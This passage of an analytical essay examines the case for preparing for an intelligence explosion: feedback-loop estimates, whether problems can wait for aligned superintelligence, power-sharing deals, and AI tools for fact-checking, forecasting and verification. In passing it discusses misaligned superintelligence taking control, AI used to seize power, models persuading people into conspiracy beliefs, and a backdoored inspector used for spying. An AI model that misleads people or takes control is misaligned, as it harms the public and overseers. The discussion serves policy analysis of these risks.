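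The conservative scenario is less conservative than it looks, though the extreme case may be too pessimistic. Researchers might have found algorithms that suit large training runs only because their runs were growing, and they might look for different ones if growth stopped.

### Whether AI progress can feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues also test the idea of a software feedback loop. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

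- the return to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the increase in AI capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. The remaining quantity must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

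Evidence on that number is poor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools did little or nothing for engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops both models, have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey by the evaluation organisation METR reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a doubling is only about 4% per point.

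But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. The engineers' figure would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the METR figure would not. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The evidence is therefore narrowly against a self-sustaining loop today, but Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

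A feedback loop could also start and then fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, which presumably helped engineers design the next one. This was technically a feedback loop, but it faded almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in AI because models will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing.

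The possibility that the feedback loop fades is a strong objection to the aggressive scenario and to claims of limitless growth, but a weaker objection to preparation. The conservative scenario doesn't use a feedback loop, and even a two-year spurt could leave a government facing decisions it isn't ready for.

### Slow adoption and expert forecasts

Progress in the laboratory may take years to affect the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Ivan Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

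AI companies can use AI to speed up their own work without waiting for other firms to adopt it. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although lines of code are a poor measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at AI research while the wider economy changes little. How much this matters for preparation depends on the problem. Mass unemployment would require ordinary employers to adopt AI, but a small group could misuse a powerful system that almost nobody else has.

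The forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system might not speed up progress much if improvements keep getting harder to find or computing power runs short. Clark's estimate is also not independent, because Anthropic is trying to build advanced AI.

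Even an 8% chance may be enough to support the first premise of the case for preparation. A government that thought there was an 8% chance of a flood within four years would normally make some plans for it. But neither the forecasts nor the evidence on feedback loops supports treating a century of progress in a decade as the expected outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse's judgement that this is "more likely than not" depends mainly on their formula for technological progress, and they admit that another reasonable formula makes the result unclear.

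### Preparation as cheap insurance

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that preparation is worthwhile even if fast change is unlikely. Much of it would waste few resources if it proved unnecessary, but would be enormously valuable if an intelligence explosion came. Waiting for certainty would mean starting too late.

One measure that requires little up front is an if-then commitment, a promise to put particular safeguards in place if a certain warning sign appears, such as clear evidence that an AI system has a dangerous new ability. Someone has to design the commitment and test AI systems for the warning sign, but AI development need not slow down unless it appears.

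The comparison with insurance leaves out the chance that preparation fails even if fast change comes, whereas an insurer has a contract to pay after a fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of fast change and a 5% chance that a project would then succeed, and that success would do 500 units of good. The project's expected value is 2.5 units, so it is worth doing if the same resources would otherwise do 1 unit of good, but not if they would do 3.

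Any assessment of preparing now also has to count what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved, and any harm from acting too early. Rules written for an intelligence explosion that never comes could be a nuisance for decades. The downside of delaying AI is hard to call small, because delay could postpone medical advances.

The insurance argument works well for an if-then commitment that takes a few people several months to write. It gives much less support to MacAskill's suggestion that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly on the newer causes. If fast change never comes, those people will have given up years of other useful work.

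## Why some problems cannot be left to aligned superintelligence

Even if fast change is coming, people might do better to defer problems, leaving them to be solved later with the help of aligned superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would produce AI systems far more capable than people at drafting treaties, weighing moral arguments and predicting the effects of policies. Some people who expect superintelligence would defer every problem except alignment itself.

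### The all-or-nothing view

The argument for leaving these problems to aligned superintelligence compares two outcomes. If superintelligence is misaligned, it takes control, and earlier plans for digital minds or outer space make no difference. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve those problems, and it will do so better and faster than people could today. On this view, preparing for the other problems adds nothing in either case, so all the effort should go into alignment. The argument doesn't depend on how likely alignment is. It is also compatible with the other problems being enormous, so listing more of them doesn't rebut it.

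MacAskill and Moorhouse call the view common and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, and Beth Barnes as sources for it. The writers who come closest to it in print add important qualifications. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or at least help with. He expected it to outdo people on policy and long-term planning, and on ethics too, so far as reasoning can settle ethical questions. People who were unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the superintelligence how they would judge it if they were more intelligent, had better memories and had thought about it for a very long time. But Bostrom warned that the system's initial goals were extremely important, and that its creators might build it to serve only themselves.

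Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compared arguing about what a friendly AI should value to planning the "Victory Party After The Revolution". Without a technical solution, he wrote, the designers' intentions have no effect on the outcome. He added that a project can fail just as easily on the last step as on the first, and that most successful revolutions go on to wreak havoc. His own proposal partly defers the question of values to the AI, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. Someone would still have to get that procedure right before switching the AI on.

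Barnes's *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* fits the view least well. It lists reasons to expect a good future if humanity survives, and reasons to expect a bad one. One worry is that AI could let a single person get their way, whereas society currently follows a mixture of many people's values, which is more reliably benevolent than the values of one person picked at random.

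A reader commenting on *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* states the view most plainly. The reader argues that if people can give an autonomous superintelligence adequate values, it will probably solve the other problems, and that if they fail badly, nothing else can help. A reply points out that people use "alignment" to mean either that an AI works out what is ethical and does it, or that it does what people want.

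If alignment means ethical behaviour, the claim that aligned AI will solve the remaining problems is almost true by definition, but alignment then includes most of the moral questions the argument was supposed to postpone. If alignment means doing what people want, the AI solves the problems its controllers want solved, so the argument needs a further assumption about those controllers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers one, that under reasonably good conditions most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. If that were right, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly great future.

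An aligned superintelligence might not solve some moral problems, because people could ignore its advice. Dickens observes that nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it persists. A dictator with a perfect adviser could likewise hear the right answer and ignore it.

Alignment may come in degrees, which makes the other half of the argument less secure too. Readers of Barnes's post discuss a near miss, in which an AI system keeps people alive but deprives them of something important to a good life. They disagree about how likely this is compared with extinction. If near misses are likely, some work could still matter after alignment has partly failed.

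MacAskill and Moorhouse's own replies are mostly about timing. They would apply even if superintelligence turned out both obedient and wise.

### Problems that arrive before the help

AI can cause a problem before it can help anyone manage it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AI that disrupts a society's ability to reason. Advertisers and propagandists have a large financial incentive to build persuasive systems, and can use these systems as soon as they work. A government that wants AI's help in regulating persuasion must first find a system it trusts and then persuade the public to trust it too.

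Their more worrying example is a seizure of power. A president or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. Nobody else could then use superintelligence to restore the balance of power when it arrived, because the people who had seized power would control it. This example is probably the best reply to the all-or-nothing view. Alignment does nothing to prevent such a seizure and may even make it easier, since an obedient system is more useful to someone seizing power than an unreliable one.

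MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that this danger would arrive before AI takeover, because AI systems with powerful human allies have an easier task than AI systems acting alone. This judgement seems plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it. If AI could replace soldiers and officials only once it was superintelligent, the danger would arrive at about the same time as the superintelligence that could help with it.

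Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so an intelligence explosion would begin before AI had solved moral and other philosophical problems. Philosophy is hard to train for because people can't reliably judge the best work. Experts can tell Kant's work from an undergraduate's, but it is less clear that they can judge whether Kant was a better philosopher than Hume. People might therefore have to make decisions about digital minds while AI advice on them was still poor. Dickens doubts that people would solve these problems in time either, so he doesn't conclude that they should work on them now.

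Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System for now. Superintelligence could then help work out who should settle where. Even this delay takes early work, because someone has to negotiate the agreement before the first probe leaves.

### Precedents, procedures and people

The best chance to influence a problem may come before the problem arises. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that governments were already setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and thought these could affect how many countries later build drone armies. They also noted that the last major agreement on outer space had lasted nearly 60 years, effectively unchanged.

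One durable treaty is only modest evidence that early rules last. For most of those 60 years, hardly anyone could have made money by breaking the space treaty. If AI made asteroids or other planets valuable, governments would have much more reason to abandon it. Early rules are more likely to survive if they give countries a reason to keep them, for instance by giving many of them a share of the proceeds.

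Time lags are another reason to start early. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. People also take time to learn, and if humans stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe. A minister who has never thought about digital minds might be unable to tell good advice about them from bad.

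Terms of office cause an even simpler delay. Suppose that an intelligence explosion began in February 2029 and lasted two years. The winner of the November 2028 election would normally be the American president throughout. Superintelligent advice on choosing leaders would come too late for that election. Chief executives' tenures are less predictable, but replacing one can also take months or years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to act early to put responsible leaders in these positions.

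Some groups will also lose their bargaining power. Machine-learning researchers currently have influence because AI companies compete to hire them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. Once AI can do their jobs, threatening to leave will have little effect.

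### Agreements behind a veil of ignorance

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the veil of ignorance, a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Their main example is a promise between the United States and China that whichever country reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

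Suppose the weaker of two countries has a 20% chance of winning, and the winner would control all resources. Its rival offers a binding agreement that gives the weaker country 20% of resources whoever wins. The weaker country's expected share is 20% either way, so its choice depends on how much it values additional resources. Let the value of a share x be √x, so a country needs four times the resources to be twice as well off.

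- A sure 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45.
- A 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0, or 0.20.

The agreement is worth more than twice as much to the weaker country as the race, and that country should accept any sure share above 4%, since √0.04 is 0.2. The stronger country also gains, because a sure 80% is worth about 0.89 to it, compared with 0.80 for an 80% chance of everything. It should accept any sure share above 64%. The two minimum shares add up to 68%, which leaves 32% of all resources for the countries to bargain over.

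This room for agreement shrinks as the stronger country becomes more likely to win. If its chance of winning is p, the room is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², or 2p(1 − p).

| Stronger country's chance of winning | Least it should accept | Least the weaker country should accept | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | none |

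The square root is a cautious choice for this calculation because it assumes less aversion to risk than people usually show. It scores 0.5 on the index economists use, while MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score above 1 and that American federal guidelines assume 1.4. At 1.4, ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, so the example works only if the loser keeps something. If the loser keeps 1%, the weaker country should prefer any sure share above about 1.6% to its 20% chance of winning. However, these index values describe ordinary people, and heads of government may be more willing to gamble.

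The argument fails for an actor who values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. Such an actor values a guaranteed 20% of all resources the same as a 20% chance of getting everything, so it gains nothing from the agreement. A leader who wants to spread an ideology across as many planets as possible might think this way. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests studying what kinds of training give AI systems linear or diminishing returns to resources, partly because systems with diminishing returns seem easier to satisfy.

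An actor who mainly wants to dominate others is even harder to satisfy. If such an actor values a share at the square of its size, a guaranteed 20% is worth only 0.04, while a 20% chance of getting everything is worth 0.20. Barnes lists the desire to conquer and dominate among historically common values. The veil of ignorance is therefore least useful with domineering leaders, the ones other people would most want to restrain.

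A linear actor might still sign to avoid the losses from a race. If sabotage or war would destroy a tenth of all resources, a 20% chance of winning the rest is worth only 18% of the original total. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise argue that a smaller share of a much larger total can be better. That argument depends on how much the race would destroy, and it can hold even when everyone knows who is ahead.

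Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. Suppose the stronger country puts its chance of winning at 95% and the weaker one puts its own at 40%. Under the square-root rule, the stronger country will demand at least 90.25% and the weaker one at least 16%, which add up to more than 100%.

Secret knowledge has a similar effect. The same forum post describes two people, Alice and Bob, who could both gain by agreeing to share their money if either loses everything. If Alice finds out beforehand whether she will lose her money, she will agree only if she is going to lose it. Bob will refuse if he knows this. A government that suspected its rival of hiding a breakthrough or a failure would have the same reason to distrust the rival's offer.

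Even two willing governments have to make their promises credible. If the stronger country won the race and kept only its agreed 80% share, its utility would fall from 1 to about 0.89, so it would be tempted to cheat. If its rival expects this, the rival has no reason to slow down or give anything up in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible commitment is very challenging and hope that AI could help, for example through technology that verifies and enforces treaties. That technology would have to arrive while the outcome of the race is still uncertain.

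They apply the same reasoning within a country. Almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but once people know they stand to gain from AI, they will resist such limits. An agreement within a country is more practical than one between rival states because legislatures and courts can already bind people who later want to escape it, provided that AI has not weakened those institutions first.

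### Changing the help itself

Early work can be useful even on a problem that people should leave to superintelligence, because it can change when help arrives, who receives it and what kind of help it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gathering data to train specialised AI systems and preparing well-defined questions for later systems to answer. Getting help a few months earlier could matter a great deal if AI research effort doubles about every 11 weeks, as their growth estimate implies.

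Aligned superintelligence may not reach the people who need its help. Purchasing rules or worries about confidential data could keep officials from using the best systems. Officials might also distrust AI, or follow only the advice they find appealing. Many already choose human advisers for their loyalty and ideology, and a superintelligent adviser would not remove that temptation. Work on access and trust has to start early because bureaucracies and habits change slowly.

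Who has access to superintelligence matters partly because access gives people power. If only the leaders of an AI company or a few people in one government could consult it, everyone else would struggle to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, with restrictions on dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

The character of the system would affect its advice too. One system might tell a politician that her opinions are correct and help her outmanoeuvre her opponents, while another might question those opinions and help only with aims that benefit society. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that rules written for today's models could set standards for much more capable ones. This depends on developers keeping the rules and on training methods still working for those models.

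### The case for waiting

The best reason to wait is how much work AI could do later. Suppose that 100 people spend ten years on a question, for a total of 1,000 years of work. An AI workforce equivalent to a million researchers could do as much in about nine hours. If nobody needs the answer before that workforce exists, the 100 people will have saved only those nine hours. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the final chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, explains his view that a discovery mainly makes information available earlier, and that for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, having the answer earlier matters little.

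This argument is strong for research but weaker for politics, because a million AI researchers can't vote in a past election or sign a treaty on behalf of a government. It is also weaker for subjects where nobody can check AI's work, such as the philosophical questions that worry Dickens.

Superintelligence might also shorten negotiations. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves imagine AI diplomats that discover deals human negotiators would miss. Each side could give its AI delegate secret information, and the delegates could forget everything except the agreement. New surveillance methods could verify that both sides comply without exposing their other secrets. These possibilities count against the claim that treaties may stay slow. The remaining delays would mostly come from law and consent, such as waiting for a parliament to vote. Frightened governments could shorten some of those too, so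 the length of past negotiations is an uncertain guide to how long future ones would take.

Nobody may know what to prepare for, either. In the thought experiment that starts in 1925, even planners who knew how fast change would come would have had to write rules for nuclear weapons before anyone had discovered fission, and for the internet before anyone had built an electronic computer. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the major developments were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone trying hard to predict them. They therefore favour work that improves decisions in general. That is reasonable, but it also implies that drafting detailed rules for particular technologies is less valuable. The planners of 1925 could have trained more officials in physics without foreseeing the bomb, but a draft treaty on future weapons would probably have covered the wrong ones.

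### Ord on early and late work

Philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives more general reasons for working early or late on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord argues that people are "nearsighted" about such threats because they see the details more clearly as the danger approaches. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that policy mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

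He gives four reasons that favour early work:

- Course setting: a change of direction does more good the sooner it happens.
- Self-improvement: people can use a skill for longer if they learn it early, and the same is true of political influence.
- Growth: early recruits can bring in more recruits, so one early hour could produce a hundred later ones.
- Serial depth: some tasks have stages that must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

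Ord thought it quite plausible that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. He was least sure about serial depth, because business examples suggested that people need to start only a couple of years ahead. A treaty may need more lead time than a business project, since governments must agree on a text before their parliaments can ratify it.

In 2014 he advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He allowed for some early research, to find out whether a risk was real and to help attract academics and donors. But he was relying on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in February 2025 the median forecast for the first general AI system on the prediction site Metaculus was mid-2030.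 In July 2026 the forecast listed there was October 2032, still only about six years away.

Ord's reasoning now supports more direct work than it did in 2014. A movement that grows by 15% a year becomes about 38 times as large in 26 years, but only 2.3 times as large in six. The threats are also closer and should be easier to see. Ord's advice is still a reason to avoid detailed plans for problems that may be decades away, and to find out which problems are urgent before hiring people to work on them.

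### A rule for starting or waiting

The conditions above suggest comparing three quantities for each problem:

- H: the date when the people making the decision can actually use superintelligent help
- D: the last date on which they can still make the decision well
- L: the time they need for steps that AI can't shorten, such as elections, training or ratification

Waiting for help from aligned superintelligence is safe only if it will arrive early enough to leave time for the slow steps, such as ratification, by the deadline. Otherwise people have to begin before the help arrives, and the latest starting date is the deadline minus the time the slow steps take. For example, suppose help arrives in 2032, two countries must agree to share power by 2033, and ratification and other slow steps take four years. Work then has to begin by 2029. If rules for a later technology are not due until 2040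 and need three years of slow steps, people can wait for help in 2032 and still have five years to spare.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence can't pin down when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should plan with this uncertainty in mind. Applying the rule therefore means asking how likely H + L is to fall after D, and how much harm a late start would do. A late start on drug discovery would deprive patients of some years of better treatment, which is serious, but researchers could still catch up. If a small group takes permanent control of a country, however, its opponents may never get another chance.

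Even if waiting for aligned superintelligence would mean missing a problem's deadline, early work is worthwhile only if people know enough about the problem to do something useful and have some prospect of success. Work on an agreement that nobody can enforce may not meet these conditions, even if the deadline is near.

| Problem | Start or wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power using AI | Start now | It could happen before superintelligence, and the winners would control any later help. |
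| Power-sharing between rival countries | Start now, beginning with enforcement | The room for agreement shrinks as the winner becomes clear, but a promise nobody can enforce is worth little. |
| Training officials and improving their access to AI | Start now | People and bureaucracies change slowly, and the work is useful for many problems. |
| Rules for space and digital minds | Start on early precedents, leave the details | Some opportunities may close early, but AI could help with most of the later questions. |
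| Moral questions that no early decision depends on | Wait | Better-equipped researchers can answer them later. |
| Searching for drug candidates by hand | Mostly wait | AI would soon swamp the results, though patients could benefit in the meantime. |
| Nanotechnology and technology that reshapes human preferences | Mostly wait | Both will probably arrive late in the explosion. |

The last two rows are MacAskill and Moorhouse's own cases for waiting, but the two still want at least a few people to become experts in nanotechnology and preference-shaping, because these could affect other problems. Such experts could also watch for signs that the expected order of developments was wrong. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that if nanotechnology came before superintelligence, humanity would have to face the dangers of nanotechnology without superintelligent help.

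Anyone who decides to wait should say what would change their mind. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared working to stop AI from turning evil with combating overpopulation on Mars. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 29*, one reader replied that a crowded Mars would be easy to notice, while the moment when useful work on AI became possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The reader suggested choosing a specific signal in advance, such as an AI system passing a particular test. For nanotechnology, the signal could be a working prototype of a self-replicating machine.

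## Preparation that improves decisions of every kind

Measures that improve decisions in general help even with problems nobody has foreseen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse favour them partly because one improvement can help with many problems at once. For example, a government that gets better advice can use it in decisions about bioweapons, digital minds and outer space.

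General measures can be worthwhile even when they do little for any single problem. Suppose that ten equally important decisions lie ahead. A tool that raises the chance that each goes well by two percentage points does as much good as a project that raises that chance by 20 points for only one. But the tool has to reach ten groups of decision-makers, and it helps only those who use it.

Companies will also build many useful AI tools without effective altruists' help, so a donor who brings a tool forward by six months should count only the good it does in those six months, plus any lasting improvement in its design. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt accept, in a paper summarised on Forethought's *Our research* page, that the general pace of AI progress limits what anyone can gain by speeding up particular tools. They still think small speed-ups could be decisive, and suggest collecting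 training data, removing barriers to adoption and securing computing power.

### Checking claims

On the social network X, users can attach "community notes" to misleading posts, and X displays a note if enough readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) reports that bots had recently begun writing some of these notes, with people still approving them. It proposes a similar service for the whole internet. One AI system would draft notes, and another would predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that a correction could appear before a false claim spread. The predictions would be checked against readers' actual ratings.

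Forethought estimates that covering one post would cost 1 to 10 cents. That is too much for each reader to pay separately, but trivial for a post with thousands of readers. The harder problems are getting websites to adopt the service and people to trust it.

The service would also be pointless if facts rarely changed anyone's mind. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that facts can change minds even about conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had doubted. In the study, 2,190 believers discussed their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the particular evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, because the study's dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues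 with AI*, gained a correction file in September 2026 and now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses.

Newer experiments support the basic finding. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 American believers to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They varied the conversation to find out which parts mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
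|---|---|
| Standard, first experiment | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Standard, second experiment | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Belief started at an average of 80.5 in both standard groups and fell by about 14% in one and 18% in the other. Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the first experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. The single-message result is encouraging for claim checkers, since a written note is more like a single message than a conversation.

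People don't seem to be simply deferring to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations reduce belief even when participants think they are talking to a person. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories about current events, which is closer to what a claim checker would face in a period of rapid change.

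Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Among those in the standard conversations who began on the "true" side of the scale, 16.5% ended on the "false" side in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. The participants had also signed up for a study, whereas someone reading the news can ignore a note or choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

### The same ability can mislead

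An AI system that can argue people out of a false belief can also argue them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative, and its arguments as stronger, than the one that argued against it.

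Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while the version arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11. A later conversation correcting the false claims also more than reversed the damage. Still, the 4.6-point rise shows that a model can mislead people with mostly true statements. One of the tools Forethought has sketched would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read. Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading could take three million tokens and cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars, so the tool makes most sense for widely read or important documents.

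AI can already persuade better than very skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's views on British policy. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

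The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. A campaign that ignores accuracy could therefore persuade people by producing claims faster than anyone can check them by hand.

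These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about permanent indoctrination, but less so about persuasion shortly before an election or a parliamentary vote.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about the opposite reaction, in which people who know that AI can argue convincingly for anything stop listening to arguments altogether. Good advice would then have as little effect as propaganda, and people would ignore the tools that were supposed to help them.

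### Reliability tracking, from data to incentives

A tool could score people on how reliable their claims are, instead of checking each claim as it appears. Forethought describes how such a reliability tracker might work, and wrote in December 2025 that early prototypes existed.

To assess a commentator who writes about AI companies, the tracker first gathers her articles, interviews and posts. It picks a sample of specific claims, records when she made them and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. If she wrote that a company lost money last year, an AI system can check the published accounts, and if she predicted that it would go bankrupt by June, the system can check in July. For vague claims, Forethought suggests scoring each plausible reading and taking a weighted average. If she wrote that AI would "transform" hospitals by 2026, the system might give 30% weight to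 a modest reading that came true and 70% to a strong reading that didn't, for a score of 0.3.

The tracker then combines the scores into separate ratings for each type of claim, and perhaps for each topic. This takes a lot of data. If 80 of 100 sampled claims are right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, and a rival who got 70 out of 100 might be just as accurate. With 400 claims each, the same ten-point gap would be fairly clear evidence that she is more accurate. Forethought thinks assessing one person could cost anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, and many readers could share the result.

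Readers would see the rating in their browser, with a warning if it was poor, and could open the evidence behind it. The hope is that this would make public figures more careful, but that depends on how much a bad rating hurts them. Suppose a bold prediction gains a commentator 1,000 subscribers and fails 80% of the time, while a careful one gains her 200 and hardly ever fails. If each recorded failure loses her L subscribers, a bold prediction gains her 1,000 − 0.8L on average. Careful predictions gain her more only if L is above 1,000. If only a few enthusiasts consult the tracker, each failure will lose her far fewer subscribers than that.

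Forethought therefore suggests starting with users who have a strong reason to care, such as financial firms that trade on companies' statements. This is probably the best choice, because if traders discount announcements from unreliable companies, those companies gain less from exaggerating, even if the public never sees the ratings. Politicians are harder to influence this way, because a single voter gains almost nothing from checking their record.

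People would also try to game the ratings. A commentator could stick to safe, boring claims or delete the ones that turned out wrong, so Forethought proposes tracking who says interesting things and who deletes posts. Unreliable figures would attack the tracker, sue its makers or set up rivals. Publishing the full method should help with all three, and would make it harder for the tracker's operators to use it against critics. Forethought's suggestion that users could choose which sources to trust on controversial questions is more doubtful. It might persuade partisans to use the tool, but each side could then get ratings that favor its own politicians.

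### Forecasting

Predictions are easier to score than most political claims, because events show whether they were right. A common method, the Brier score, takes the probability someone gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect the lowest score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

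An AI forecaster could build a track record on thousands of such questions before anyone relied on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people would then also trust it on subjects that are harder to check. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes a public platform where anyone could ask for a forecast, and another that sets out the likely consequences of different choices.

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that expert forecasters still beat the best language models on a test called ForecastBench. The models have changed so much since then that this result is a poor guide to how they would compare with experts in late 2026. Even if the models clearly won, a minister deciding whether to sign a treaty would need forecasts of what will happen if she signs and if she doesn't, and only one of those forecasts can be tested. A good record on ordinary questions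 is also weaker evidence of how well a model would forecast an intelligence explosion, which has no close precedent.

### Negotiation and verification

Two sides may agree on the facts and still fail to find a deal. A negotiation over ten issues with three options each has 59,049 possible packages. An AI mediator, like the AI diplomats MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, could search these and suggest some that both sides could accept. *Concrete projects* describes such tools as most promising for complicated diplomatic or commercial negotiations, where people can't search all the compromises themselves.

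AI could also verify a deal without exposing secrets. If two countries agreed to limit a type of weapon, an AI inspector could read each country's confidential records and report only whether that country had kept to the limit. The same approach could help companies license trade secrets.

Both sides would have to be able to trust the inspector, and a hidden backdoor would make it ideal for spying. Even honest answers could reveal too much if a country could ask unlimited questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among about a million. Forged records could also fool it. *Concrete projects* expects that developers could build many coordination tools with existing models, but an assistant that suggests compromises is much closer to being usable than an inspector that rival armies would accept.

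Better coordination can harm outsiders. Companies could use a private mediator to fix prices, and officials could use one to plan a coup. Developers would need to decide which deals their systems should refuse to help with.

### AI character and independent tests

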